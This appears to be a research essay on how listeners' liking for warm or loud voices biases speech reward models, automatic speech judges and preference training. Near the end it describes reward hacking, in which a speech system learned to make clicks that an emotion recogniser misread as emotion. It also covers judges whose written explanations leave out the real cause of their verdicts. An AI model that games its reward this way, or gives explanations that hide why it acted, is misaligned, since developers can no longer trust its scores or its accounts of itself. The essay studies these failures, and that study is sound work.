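Preference and task success are only weakly correlated across the 21 systems on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard (about 0.28, or 0.19 without one system that completed only 29% of its tasks). The preference scores also cover the 20 scenarios that don't involve an action, which probably weakens the correlation somewhat.

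Callers often can't tell that a task has failed, so their votes for an agent that failed it don't measure delivery bias. Artificial Analysis notes in *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) that a model can sound as if it has completed an action when it hasn't. If an AI receptionist says that the appointment is booked, the caller can't know that the diary is still empty. Someone who only read the transcript could make the same mistake.

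Speed matters as well. The most preferred system took 0.96 seconds to start speaking, and the least preferred took 1.54. In the calls Artificial Analysis reviewed, popular systems also tended to sound more natural and make fewer odd noises. Voice Showdown removes differences in speed before people vote, but in a live call, that would mean delaying the faster system.

### Would a friendly wrong answer beat a flat right one?

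The most direct test would record a right and a wrong answer, each in a warm and a flat voice. Raters would hear the recordings in pairs and say which answer was correct, or which they preferred. The most informative pair would be the right answer in a flat voice against the wrong answer in a warm one.

Suppose raters choose the right answer 90% of the time when the voice is the same (odds of 9 to 1), and the warm voice 60% of the time when the answer is the same (1.5 to 1). Under the Bradley–Terry model, they would then choose a right answer in a flat voice over a wrong answer in a warm voice 86% of the time (6 to 1). But if the mistake were hard to spot, and the right answer normally won only 60% of the time, raters would split evenly. A modest preference for warmth could therefore matter a lot when the difference in content is subtle. A warm voice might also make people less likely to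 notice a mistake, which would add to its advantage.

A limited search of preprints found no experiment of this kind with spoken AI replies. The closest studies each lack part of the design. Cohn and colleagues added a voice to accurate answers, Zhang and colleagues used different voices to promote false ones, and Broukhim and colleagues used one voice for every reply in their main experiment.

*What's the Difference?* (2026) describes another closely related study, in which people diagnosed themselves with the help of an AI that had either a human-like or a machine-like voice. Participants heard a clear difference between the voices on seven of the eight qualities they rated, which included warmth, naturalness and competence. The AI had a large effect on whether people changed their diagnosis and how confident they felt, but the voice made no detectable difference to either. The AI's effect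 on confidence was 1.01 points on the rating scale, and it differed by 0.05 points between the voices (95% confidence interval −0.33 to 0.24).

This is evidence against the voice having a large effect on how people use an AI's advice, although it doesn't rule out an effect about a third as large as the AI's own effect on confidence. It is weaker evidence about votes, because participants were deciding about a diagnosis rather than comparing two replies. A preference too weak to change a decision could still settle a close vote.

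## How does a liking for a voice become a training reward?

If raters vote for replies in a pleasant voice, a reward model trained on those votes scores pleasant voices higher, and an assistant trained with that model learns to sound more pleasant. How much its delivery changes depends on how much raters liked the pleasant voice and how much the assistant's delivery varied before training. Its delivery can therefore change more than its content, even when raters care more about content.

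### Where the labels come from

Some reward models for speech learn from pairs in which the model's builders, rather than voters, chose the winner in advance. *SDiaReward*, the model described earlier as a measure of expressiveness, learned from 11,630 such pairs of conversations.

About 80% of the pairs match a recording of real people, mostly from YouTube interviews and podcasts, with a synthetic version of the same conversation in cloned voices. The real recording is always marked as the better one. For the remaining 2,250 pairs, language models wrote a dialogue in formal English and then rewrote it with fillers such as "um" and unfinished sentences. The same speech system read both versions, and the casual version is always preferred. The builders confirmed that the casual scripts also produced more realistic pauses and breaths, so the delivery changed along with the words.

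People later listened to 20 randomly drawn pairs as a check. They agreed with the label 76.7% of the time, so the labels are only a rough guide to what listeners prefer.

Warmth also appears in the instructions for an AI model that helped filter the data. On one scale, a reply gets the top score for "high interpersonal warmth" and the lowest for behaving like a cold information-retrieval machine. This may not have affected the data much, because the stated rule for keeping a pair depends only on whether the content is adequate and the dialogue coherent.

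Ji, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *WavReward*, also worked from a rule. Their dataset, ChatReward-30K, contains 30,000 spoken exchanges. GPT-4 wrote three replies to each user, and each type had a starting score. A relevant reply with suitable delivery started at 5, a relevant reply of similar quality with deliberately unsuitable delivery at 3, and an irrelevant reply at 1. Speech systems voiced the replies, and five experts checked the results and adjusted some of them. In one example, a user asks about giving gifts in Britain and wants the answer in English. The middle reply gives good advice in Chinese, and the worst is about a pet turtle that has learned to dance salsa.

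Under this rule, an irrelevant reply can't outscore a relevant one, however pleasant the voice. But once a reply is relevant, only its delivery can raise the score from 3 to 5. The scoring instructions assign 1 point to any incorrect answer, so a reply with a wrong date should score 1, but a model trained on examples about dancing turtles may not learn to notice the error. Suitable delivery isn't always warm, since a user may ask for a loud or angry voice. In some of the exchanges, though, the assistant should infer that a crying user needs gentle comfort.

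*SpeechJudge* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected votes from 69 annotators on 99,000 pairs of synthetic recordings, with two or three people judging each pair. The recordings in each pair were of the same text. Annotators marked whether each recording got the words right, then chose the one that sounded more natural and more like a real person. The guidelines describe natural intonation as "expressive, not flat or mechanical", so annotators who favoured a lively reading were following instructions.

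Even when asked about accuracy and naturalness separately, annotators tended to find a recording more natural if it was much easier to understand than the other one in the pair. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept only pairs in which a speech recogniser's error rates differed by less than 12 percentage points. This cut the data from 79,000 pairs, with ties already removed, to 44,000. Delivery bias is the same kind of spillover in reverse, in which the voice affects how listeners rate the words.

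| Data | Same words on both sides? | Who decides the label? | Separate scores for content and delivery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SDiaReward*, real and synthetic speech | Yes | Builders: real speech wins | No |
| *SDiaReward*, casual and formal speech | No, but the same meaning | Builders: casual speech wins | No |
| Ji and colleagues' ChatReward-30K | No | Builders' rule, adjusted by experts | No, one score for both |
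| Zhang and colleagues' SpeechJudge | Yes | Annotators | Yes, for reading accuracy and naturalness |

Other developers combine these approaches. *UniSRM* (2026) describes a reward model that learned from preferences labelled by Google's Gemini. For the final stage of training and for testing, the developers kept only the labels that matched the majority of human judgments. For the text-to-speech system *M5-TTS* (2026), developers trained a reward model on about 100,000 pairs judged by people, and it can score naturalness and expressiveness separately. *REAL* (2026) adds the reasons for each preference and links them to specific stretches of audio, which could help developers see what earned a high score.

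None of the three main datasets shows how listeners weigh a small mistake against a nicer voice. The paired replies in Zhang and colleagues' dataset have the same words, and those in *SDiaReward* have the same meaning, if not the same words, so they can teach a model which delivery is better but not how much delivery should count. ChatReward-30K includes better answers in the wrong voice, but its worse answers are irrelevant rather than slightly wrong. Votes on ordinary replies, such as those in Voice Showdown, reflect the trade-off but don't separate the effects of content and delivery.

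### A vote as the sum of two preferences

A simple model of such a vote gives every reply a content score and a delivery score. The log-odds that reply A beats reply B are then:

log-odds = a × (A's content − B's content) + b × (A's delivery − B's delivery)

The weights a and b measure how much raters care about correctness and delivery, respectively. This is the Bradley–Terry model from earlier, with each reply's strength split into those two parts. When raters are supposed to judge only correctness, any nonzero b is delivery bias.

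Suppose that a, the weight on content, is 1, that b, the weight on delivery, is 0.6, and that a higher delivery score means a warmer voice. These numbers are invented, as are those in later calculations unless they come from a named study. If reply A is one unit better in content and both replies sound equally warm, A wins 73% of votes. But if A is also two units less warm, the log-odds are 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and A wins only 45%. Most votes then go to the reply with worse content, even though these raters care more about a unit of content than a unit of warmth.

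Developers sometimes choose the weights themselves. To create training pairs for one of the methods they compared, Chen and colleagues sampled eight spoken replies to a prompt and had an AI judge score each one from 1 to 5 for meaning and for sound. They averaged the two scores, which sets a and b equal, and paired the best reply with the worst if their averages differed by at least half a point.

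For example, the lowest-ranked of the eight replies might be fully correct but rather monotonous, scoring 5 for meaning and 3 for sound, an average of 4. The highest-ranked might leave out a minor detail but sound excellent, scoring 4 for meaning and 5 for sound, an average of 4.5. The gap is just large enough to keep the pair, so training would favour the less complete answer.

Real votes won't follow the formula exactly. It adds the same amount for a warm voice whatever the reply says, which would be wrong if warmth also hides mistakes. Raters also differ in taste. Even after removing ties, Zhang and colleagues found that two randomly chosen annotators agreed on only 69% of pairs. The weight b is therefore an average, and it could be close to zero if half the raters liked a warm voice and the other half disliked it equally.

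### Why more votes don't remove the bias

A reward model receives only the recordings and the votes on them, without separate scores for content and delivery. If raters vote according to the formula, the reward that best predicts their votes is a × content + b × delivery.

A reward model that ignored delivery would predict that the better but colder reply wins 73% of votes, but that reply actually wins 45%. Training would correct this error by giving warmth some weight. If the model had ignored content instead, training would correct it in the same way. The votes don't show which of the raters' reasons were legitimate, so the model learns b as accurately as it learns a.

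More votes reduce random error but not this bias, which isn't random. With 100 votes on this pair, the better reply's share would usually fall between about 35% and 55%, so a developer couldn't tell which reply raters preferred. With 10,000 votes, it would fall between about 44% and 46%, and the developer could be confident that the better reply loses. A reward model trained on those votes would estimate b more precisely, but the estimate would settle on 0.6 rather than zero.

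Estimating both weights requires pairs that differ in both content and delivery. If every pair has equally good content, a × (content difference) is always zero, and the votes fit any value of a equally well. A reward model trained only on such pairs may still react to content when it scores ordinary replies, but it won't have learned how from the votes. Meta's *GSRM* (2026) predicts how natural speech sounds and isn't meant to rate the content of answers.

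The reward model must also receive audio to reward a warm tone directly. But if friendly wording usually comes with a friendly tone, a model that receives only transcripts may learn to reward the wording when listeners were voting for the voice.

### How training magnifies a preference

When developers train an assistant to earn higher scores, they usually also penalise it for moving too far from the starting model, because otherwise it might produce strange speech that happens to score well. For example, Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026) keep a frozen copy of the starting model for comparison in *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems with Reinforcement Learning*.

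The usual penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. If p₀ is the probability of a reply under the starting model and p its probability under the trained one, the KL divergence is the average of ln(p/p₀) over the trained model's replies. Training then tries to maximise:

average reward − k × KL divergence

A larger k keeps the assistant closer to where it started. The solution takes only a few lines:

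1. For a reward r, the quantity to maximise is the average of r − k × ln(p/p₀), which equals −k times the average of ln[p / (p₀ × e^(r/k))].
2. This is largest when p is proportional to p₀ × e^(r/k). In other words, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(r/k) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
3. Suppose a score x starts out normally distributed, with mean m and variance v, and has weight w in the reward. The new distribution is proportional to exp[−(x − m)²/(2v) + wx/k].
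4. Completing the square turns this into exp[−(x − m − wv/k)²/(2v)] times a constant. That is a normal distribution with the same variance, but its mean is higher by wv/k.

If content and delivery vary independently, e^(r/k) splits into one factor for each, so the result applies to them separately:

rise in average score = weight × variance / k

Suppose the assistant's replies vary little in content but a lot in delivery, and k is 0.5:

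| | Content | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in the reward | 1 | 0.6 |
| Variance before training | 0.25 | 1 |
| Rise in average score | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Contribution to the rise in reward | 0.5 | 0.72 |

Training changes delivery more than twice as much as content, although raters give content more weight. This is because training can only favour replies that the assistant already sometimes produces. If its answers are all about equally good but its voice ranges from flat to very friendly, there are many friendly replies to favour but few with better content.

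The average reward rises by 1.22, and 59% of the increase comes from delivery, though the developer might take it as a general improvement. An average reply from the trained assistant would beat an average reply from the original in 77% of votes. If people judged only the content, it would win 62%.

### Does delivery really vary more than content?

The example depends on delivery varying more than content, but Chen and colleagues found the opposite. The variances given earlier for VITA-Audio were 1.07 for meaning and 0.39 for sound. For Kimi-Audio, another speech model, they were 0.91 and 0.51.

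With the invented weights of 1 for content and 0.6 for delivery, the formula predicts that VITA-Audio's content would improve about 4.6 times as much as its delivery, and Kimi-Audio's about three times as much. Delivery would improve more than content only if raters gave a point of delivery at least 2.8 times the weight of a point of content for VITA-Audio, or 1.8 times for Kimi-Audio.

This is some evidence against the idea that training will mostly change the voice. But it covers only two models, with 40 prompts each, and some of the variance is probably noise in the human scores. The sound scores also covered clarity, pronunciation and pacing as well as emotional tone, so they don't show how much the replies varied in warmth alone. The balance could also differ in a stronger model. If nearly all its answers are correct, their content can't vary much in quality, but their delivery could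 still range from flat to theatrical.

The formula gives the end point of training, which real training may never reach. Chen and colleagues set their penalty weight at only 0.01, so low that the formula predicts scores far above the top of a five-point scale. Training would have to stop long before reaching such scores, so the ratio between the two rises is more informative than their size.

The formula also assumes that more warmth always increases the reward. If listeners like a friendly voice but dislike a gushing one, the reward should level off and then fall. If it peaks two units above the assistant's starting average, with the same initial slope of 0.6, average warmth would rise by 0.75 instead of 1.2. But the reward model may never learn where the peak is unless the training data include some overdone voices that lost their comparisons.

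### When would the answers get worse?

In the example, the answers improve by 0.5 in content, and they would improve by the same amount if listeners had no liking for warm voices (b = 0). A large change in an assistant's voice is therefore not evidence that its answers have got worse.

The preference for expressive delivery can still limit how much the content improves. Some developers may stop training once the assistant has moved a certain distance from the starting model, instead of fixing k. Changes to the voice then use up part of that distance. In the example, the total KL divergence is 1.22, of which 0.72 comes from changes in delivery. If all of it had come from changes in content, the average content score would have risen by 0.78 instead of 0.5.

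For content to get worse, warmth and quality have to conflict in the replies that the assistant produces. Perhaps its friendlier replies also tend to be vaguer, or more inclined to agree with a mistaken user. The covariance measures this tendency, and is negative when warmer replies have worse content. Applying the same derivation to two related scores gives:

rise in content = (a × content variance + b × covariance) / k

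rise in delivery = (b × delivery variance + a × covariance) / k

The extra term appears because favouring warm replies also favours whatever usually comes with them. With the same invented weights, variances and k, the results are:

| Correlation between warmth and quality | Covariance | Change in content | Change in delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | +0.25 | +0.80 | +1.70 |
| 0 | 0 | +0.50 | +1.20 |
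| −0.5 | −0.25 | +0.20 | +0.70 |
| −0.9 | −0.45 | −0.04 | +0.30 |

Even a correlation of −0.5 between warmth and content quality only slows the improvement in content. Content gets worse only when the two conflict very strongly, with a covariance below −(a × content variance)/b. Here that threshold is about −0.42, or a correlation of −0.83. If warmer replies also tend to have better content, the liking for warmth helps content improve.

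A weaker negative correlation is enough to make content fall when raters care more about delivery or when content varies less. If b were 1.5 instead of 0.6, a correlation of −0.33 would be enough. With the variances that Chen and colleagues measured, however, no correlation could make content fall unless b were larger than a. The same data could also show whether meaning and sound tend to conflict.

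The covariance also depends on how the voice assistant works. In a cascade with a fixed voice setting, the voice stays much the same whether the answer is good or bad. Training only the language model that writes the replies can't make the voice itself warmer, though it may make the wording friendlier. A single model that produces both words and speech can link them in more ways. It might use a soothing voice mainly when avoiding a question, and rewarding soothing voices would then encourage it to avoid more questions.

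Developers can partly separate delivery from content when they build the training pairs. Arora and colleagues made separate sets for meaning, audio quality, intelligibility and emotion, with 165,700 pairs in total. Both replies in each audio-quality or emotion pair have the same text, so a preference between them can't be due to wording. But they trained on all four sets together, so the balance between content and delivery depends partly on the mix of pairs developers choose, as well as on what listeners prefer.

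## Do automatic speech judges share the bias?

Speech judges are AI models that rate recordings in place of human listeners. They share some of listeners' preferences but also have their own. In one experiment, both judges and listeners favoured louder speech and marked down sad speech. Some judges also favoured happy speech, while listeners leaned towards a neutral voice.

### Why developers replace listeners

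Some speech judges are general-purpose models, such as Google's Gemini, that follow written instructions about what to listen for. Others have had extra training on speech ratings.

Cost is the main reason for using automatic speech judges. Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026) estimate in *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* that Salesforce would pay about 100 times as much to have its customer-service calls rated by people as by Gemini. In *Hearing Between the Lines*, Chandra, Miller and colleagues (2026) paid $12.53 for GPT-4o to compare about 500 pairs of spoken replies, or about 2.5 cents a pair.

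Preference training needs far more ratings than a ranking does, because the assistant produces thousands of new recordings in the process. In *Multi-Dimensional Prosody Judgment For Live Streaming Speech Synthesis*, Guan, Lu and colleagues (2026) considered even Gemini too expensive for this, so they trained a smaller model to reproduce its judgments. Their judge rates synthetic hosts for live shopping streams, using a scoring guide that includes warmth and energy as merits. Those criteria suit a sales host, but a developer who reused the judge for a voice assistant would be rewarding warmth and energy by design.

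### Scoring one clip or comparing two

An automatic judge can score each recording separately, often from 1 to 5, or compare two recordings and pick the better one. *AudioJudge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods with GPT-4o on pairs of clips that people had already rated. When the model compared the clips directly, it agreed with the human ratings on 66% to 71% of pairs, depending on the dataset. When it scored each clip separately and the higher-scoring clip counted as its choice, agreement fell to between 47% and 53%, which is no better than guessing.

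Comparing clips also makes a judge more sensitive to differences that shouldn't matter. Huo and colleagues added a second of silence to both ends of some recordings. The reward model UniSRM gave them almost the same scores as the originals when it rated each clip separately. In direct comparisons, the versions with added silence won only 7% of the time.

The order of the clips can affect an automatic judge's choice more than anything in them. Guan and colleagues found that a judge trained on the SpeechJudge data chose the second clip 67% of the time. In *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*, Park, Chan and colleagues (2026) joined two clips into one recording and asked six models to choose between them. One model, Qwen3-Omni-Thinking, picked the same position in every trial, even after the clips were swapped.

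Automatic judges also tend not to declare ties. *ParaPairAudioBench* (Jeon, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) included pairs in which both clips fitted a requested speaking style equally well or equally badly. People correctly called these a tie 85% of the time, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did so only 18% of the time. When a judge picks a winner between equally good clips, its choice will often depend on something irrelevant.

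### Louder clips and fuller sentences

Huo and colleagues tested six automatic judges. Two came from the SpeechJudge project, one that scores single clips and one that compares pairs. The other four (UniSRM, SQ-LLM, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro) can do both. The researchers changed one property of the speech at a time and presented every pair in both orders, so that any bias toward the first or second position would cancel out. Fifteen native or near-native English speakers also gave 449 judgments on 60 of the pairs.

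For the loudness test, the researchers made copies of 80 synthetic sentences at different volumes. The loudest copy was 6 decibels above the original, which roughly doubles the amplitude of the sound wave. For the wording test, they used 149 pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one short and one fuller. One short sentence was "Perth is used for other settlements worldwide", and the fuller version had twice as many words and a grammatical error. For the emotion test, they used recordings of ten human speakers, each reading the same 20 sentences in neutral, happy, sad and angry voices.

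The table gives the share of comparisons won by the first-named version, with a tie counting as half a win:

| | Louder v. original | Fuller v. shorter | Happy v. neutral | Sad v. neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechJudge | 54.1% | 57.0% | 47.8% | 39.2% |
| UniSRM | 57.5% | 84.6% | 59.8% | 55.5% |
| SQ-LLM | 59.1% | 75.5% | 55.1% | 32.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.6% | 66.4% | 47.0% | 36.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.6% | 70.1% | 55.8% | 37.2% |
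| Average of judges | 57.8% | 70.7% | 53.1% | 40.3% |
| Listeners | 61.2% | 54.7% | 40.7% | 21.7% |

All five judges that compare pairs favoured the louder clip, and listeners favoured it slightly more. This shared preference isn't a good guide to quality, because anyone can turn up the volume without improving the speech. The original clips were fairly quiet, so listeners may have found the louder ones easier to hear. When the increase was only 3 decibels, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge with a reliable preference.

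The judges differed from listeners much more on wording. They preferred the fuller sentence, while listeners had no clear preference. Length alone doesn't explain the judges' preference, because they didn't choose the short sentence more often when the researchers padded it with silence or played it twice. Telling Gemini 3.1 Pro to ignore length barely changed its preference for the fuller sentence (70.1% to 69.5%). The judges were supposed to rate the quality of the speech, but the wording influenced their ratings, which is the reverse of delivery influencing ratings of content.

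### Happy and sad voices

Listeners and judges both tended to prefer neutral speech to sad speech, though listeners did so more strongly and UniSRM favoured sad speech. When happy speech was compared with neutral, listeners on average leaned towards the neutral recordings and judges towards the happy ones. UniSRM, SQ-LLM and Gemini 3.1 Pro significantly favoured the happy recordings, while the other two judges had no clear preference.

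The experiment can't show that automatic judges favor warmth and people don't, because Huo and colleagues asked listeners which recording had "better overall naturalness and speech quality", not which speaker they would rather talk to. In the customer-service study, those two kinds of question produced different rankings of the same voices.

The speakers were also acting. A line such as "One two three, where is your breakfast" gives a speaker no reason to be happy, so a cheerful reading may sound forced when a neutral one doesn't. Happy speech isn't necessarily warm either, since an excited speaker may not sound caring.

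Listeners heard only 15 of the happy–neutral pairs. The 95% confidence interval for their preference for the happy voice runs from 32.6% to 48.8%, which suggests a mild liking for the neutral voice, but in a separate test the difference from an even split was not significant. The judges' average comes from all 200 pairs, so some of the gap between judges and listeners could be due to which 15 the listeners heard.

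The judges' preference for happy speech wasn't very robust. When they scored one clip at a time, only Gemini 3.1 Pro gave happy recordings reliably higher scores than neutral ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave them lower scores. The order of the clips also had a large effect in the emotion test. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, UniSRM's results in the two orders differed by an average of 0.80. Its 59.8% for happy speech is a small preference that remains after the much larger effect of position cancels out.

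The experiment shows that some judges rate the quality of happy speech higher than listeners probably would. A developer who replaced listeners with one of these judges could end up with a more cheerful assistant that people didn't find any more natural. This isn't delivery bias, since the question was about the speech itself. Huo and colleagues didn't test whether a happy voice can make a judge accept a wrong answer.

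### Explanations that don't explain the verdict

Many judges write a short explanation before giving their verdict, but these explanations may not help developers catch this sort of mistake. Huo and colleagues searched them for words naming what they had changed in each test. In the loudness test, none of UniSRM's explanations contained words such as "loud" or "volume", and fewer than 1% mentioned level, amplitude or decibels. All of the explanations mentioned prosody, naturalness or quality.

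For example, the SpeechJudge model gave the neutral reading of the breakfast sentence 9 out of 10 and the sad reading 2. It called the sad reading, which was a recording of a human speaker, "very flat and robotic" and criticised its slow pace and unnatural pauses. Some of this fairly describes how sad people talk, but the model's explanation never mentions that the speaker might be sad.

The fault is hard to spot because the explanation looks the same whether or not the verdict is sound. A developer told that one clip has more natural prosody has no reason to check the volume. The explanation can match the verdict and still leave out its cause. Developers would need to change one property at a time, as Huo and colleagues did, to find that cause.

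The judges sometimes detected more obvious changes. When a clip contained the same sentence twice, four of them mentioned the repetition in 6% to 28% of their explanations. Word counts can also miss what a judge detects, since it may detect a change in loudness without writing about it.

Asking a judge to score qualities separately doesn't necessarily help. Guan and colleagues' first judge rated fluency, intonation, emotion and hosting style before giving an overall verdict. On a test set of 140 pairs, its four ratings favored the same clip in every pair, and they matched people's judgments of those qualities only 48% of the time. This resembles an extreme form of the halo effect in human ratings.

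### What agreement with listeners can hide

Developers usually check a judge by measuring how well it agrees with people, and some judges do well. Chiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles*, asked four speech models to say 20 sentences in specified styles, such as a trembling, frightened voice. Four people and two AI judges then scored each recording from 1 to 5. They scored recordings one at a time, rather than comparing pairs, because the researchers thought it would be hard to choose between two equally bad ones.

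Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores had an average correlation of 0.64 with each person's, compared with 0.60 between one person and another. GPT-4o's correlation with people was only 0.36. In a second task, the speech models acted out conversations, and the judges rated how well the speaking style suited the situation. The correlation between people was much lower here (0.25), and slightly below their correlation with Gemini (0.32) and GPT-4o (0.31). The researchers combined five answers from each automatic judge for every recording, which makes its scores steadier than one person's and probably raises its correlations a little.

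This is good evidence that Gemini can check for a described style, but weaker evidence about whether it favors warm voices in general, because its instructions specified what to reward. Under those instructions, a warm, relaxed reading of the frightened line should get a low score. Chiang and colleagues also caution that their results apply only to speaking style, not to speech models' replies in general.

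Sayyad and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash and three people rate 209 customer-service recordings. On how natural the prosody sounded, the correlation between Gemini's ranking of the recordings and a person's was 0.08, compared with 0.11 between two people's. Gemini came close to the human level of agreement, but that means little because the people barely agreed with each other.

The same study shows how a judge can confuse sound quality with delivery. When the researchers distorted eight of the recordings, people lowered their audio clarity ratings for all eight but did not change their prosody ratings. Gemini lowered its prosody rating for four and its clarity rating for none.

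Another difficulty is that two spoken AI replies nearly always have different words. Jeon and colleagues asked which of two clips better fitted a style such as whispering. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 84% of the time when the clips had the same words but only 37% when the words differed, close to the 33% expected from guessing. People scored about 85% in both cases. A judge that does well in tests with matched wording may therefore do much worse on ordinary replies.

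A judge can also agree with people without using the sound. Chandra and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash pairs of replies from SpeakBench, a test whose requests specify how the assistant should speak. Its verdicts matched the original human votes 51% of the time with the audio and 60% with only transcripts. A student then relabelled the pairs, judging delivery separately. The audio judge matched those delivery labels only 21% of the time, slightly worse than guessing among the four options, partly because the student was strict and rated both replies as bad in most pairs.

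Park and colleagues found that models may also rely on written hints. Gemini 3 Flash correctly identified emotions from recordings alone 47% of the time. When the researchers paired the recordings with written descriptions that included the wrong emotion, its accuracy fell to 10%.

### How a biased judge can still rank systems well

Manakul and colleagues used their SpeakBench to rank 13 voice systems. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare the replies three times, once each for content, delivery and sound quality, and took the majority verdict. This ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the one based on human votes, where 1 would mean an identical order. GPT-4o reached 0.93 on written chatbot conversations that the researchers had converted to speech.

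The judges were much less accurate on individual replies. In a larger test using the spoken chatbot conversations, GPT-4o matched only 56% of the human votes, compared with 33% for guessing, yet its ranking of the systems had a correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking. It also showed clear biases toward longer replies and toward the first clip. When people had called a tie between replies of different lengths, GPT-4o chose the longer one 49% of the time and the shorter one 38%. On a set of naturalness comparisons, it picked whichever clip came first in both orders for about a third of the pairs.

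These results are compatible because errors on individual replies can cancel out. If a judge favours long replies but every system gives a similar mix of long and short ones, no system gains much. Manakul and colleagues add that the length bias mainly affects close calls. In the spoken chatbot conversations, they also chose the voices at random, so a bias toward a particular voice couldn't consistently help one system. The high correlation on that test therefore doesn't show whether the judge favours warm voices.

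Even a bias that always helps the same system may barely change the correlation between a judge's ranking and the human one if the systems differ a lot in quality. In the human votes on SpeakBench, the best system won 80% of its comparisons and the worst won 12%. Suppose the seventh-best system, which won 56%, spoke 6 decibels louder than the rest, and a judge otherwise agreed perfectly with people. In Huo's test, judges preferred the louder clip 57.8% of the time on average, which is equivalent to adding 0.31 to the log-odds of a win. That bias would raise the system's win rate to about 64% and move it from seventh place to fourth, but the correlation would still be 0.97.

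The same bias in a judge is more serious in preference training, which often compares several replies from one assistant to the same request. These replies may be almost equally good, so an extra 0.31 for loudness, or for a cheerful tone, could decide many of the comparisons. The errors don't cancel out, because the assistant can earn the extra reward on every reply by always speaking that way.

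## What has training on these rewards done to speech models?

Training on speech rewards has made one model sound clearly more natural to listeners, but badly designed rewards have produced clicks, gibberish and flat speech. None of the experiments shows that people's liking for warm voices has made a deployed assistant less accurate. The closest evidence comes from a study of text models in which training for warm wording raised error rates, although a later study disputes that the warmth caused the increase.

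### Meta's reward for natural speech

Meta's *GSRM*, the naturalness predictor mentioned earlier, shows a reward for delivery doing roughly what its developers wanted. They generated 6,579 synthetic conversations between a user and an assistant, each about 50 seconds long, and about seven people rated each one. The raters marked any mispronounced words and gave scores from 1 to 5 for:

- expressive intensity, or how vivid or subdued the speech sounded
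- expressive correctness, or whether the expression suited the words and the conversation
- intonation
- pacing
- breaths, pauses and fillers such as "um"
- overall human-likeness

Like the scheme in *Beyond Naturalness*, this scores the amount of expression separately from its fit.

To measure agreement, the researchers split each conversation's raters into two random groups and compared the groups' average scores for human-likeness. The correlation was 0.53. With three or four people in each group, that implies a correlation of about 0.25 between two individual raters.

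The researchers then trained a model, GSRM, to predict the ratings from the audio. On conversations from a different speech system, its predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with people's average ratings. The researchers conclude that this is close to the upper limit, which they take to be 0.53, the correlation between the average ratings from two halves of the raters. But they compared GSRM with the average of all the raters, which is less noisy than the average of half of them. By a standard calculation, a perfect predictor would reach about 0.83, so GSRM still misses a lot of what raters agree on.

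GSRM's predictions depend most on pitch. The training examples included measurements of the pitch, loudness and length of each vowel, and when the researchers left out pitch, the correlation fell by more than 0.12. Length mattered less, and loudness less still. Livelier pitch doesn't necessarily score higher, since GSRM's written analyses describe wide pitch movement favorably in some words and as exaggerated in others. These analyses aren't a reliable guide to what raters were thinking, because GPT-4o wrote the reasoning in the training examples after seeing the human ratings, with instructions to make it look independent.

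For preference training, GSRM also scores a transcript of each reply. It can rate whether the wording is simple, spontaneous and suited to the conversation, but only the simplicity score, which favours casual words and short sentences, went into the reward. The reward was a plain average of that score and the scores for sound, so a reply that became one point more intense and one point less appropriate would get the same reward. The average doesn't measure whether the answer is true, so "either twenty-eight or twenty-nine" could get full marks if it was spoken well.

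The researchers used this reward to train a speech model on 9,200 spoken prompts. They then compared it with the original on 50 new prompts, with five people judging each pair of replies:

| | Trained model better | Original better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 82% | 12% | 6% |
| Tone | 74% | 18% | 8% |
| Intonation | 66% | 16% | 18% |
| Pacing | 60% | 10% | 30% |

The test used only fifty prompts, but the improvement in naturalness is too large to be luck (95% confidence interval for the 82%, about 69% to 90%). The improvement probably isn't just extra cheerfulness, because the tone question asked whether the emotion suited the conversation and gave "too cheerful" as an example of a fault.

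The raters didn't compare correctness. The prompts covered small talk, emotional well-being, and requests to speak or behave in a certain way, so the comparison could easily have missed a decline in factual accuracy. The comparison is good evidence that this kind of reward changes delivery, but it provides almost no evidence about how the reward affects the content of the answers.

### Clicks that passed for emotion

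A reward model only approximates what listeners want, so training can raise the score by making the speech worse. Researchers call this reward hacking. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe a case in *RRPO* involving CosyVoice2, a text-to-speech system they were training to sound angry, happy, sad, surprised or fearful on request.

The reward came from an emotion recogniser. If the system was supposed to sound happy, the reward rose with the probability the recogniser assigned to "happy". The training method, DiffRO, works backwards through the recogniser to calculate which small changes to the speech would raise the score. This raises the score efficiently, including by exploiting the recogniser's mistakes. The system began to produce mouth clicks and harsh bursts on consonants such as "p" and "t", because the recogniser misclassified them as emotion.

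The reward couldn't reveal the problem, since the clicks raised it. Wang and colleagues therefore asked 20 native Mandarin speakers to rate samples from each version of the system from 1 to 5:

| Version | Emotion | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.27 | 3.65 |
| Trained to imitate emotional recordings | 3.52 | 3.72 |
| Trained with the ordinary emotion reward | 3.65 | 3.61 |
| Trained with a more robust emotion reward | 3.78 | 3.81 |

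The ordinary reward made the speech sound more emotional, but also slightly less natural than simple imitation did. The difference in naturalness is only 0.11 points, and the margins of error overlap (±0.13 and ±0.07), so the ratings alone are weak evidence of reward hacking. The clicks the researchers heard are stronger evidence.

To make the recogniser harder to fool, they trained it to assign labels with less confidence, to handle overlapping clips with different emotions, and to resist small distortions. It also became more accurate on recordings from other sources, improving from 64% to 82% on one Mandarin dataset but only from 66% to 68% on an English one. The speech system trained with this recogniser got the highest ratings for both emotion and naturalness, so a reward for emotion needn't make speech less natural.

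### What happens when style is the only goal

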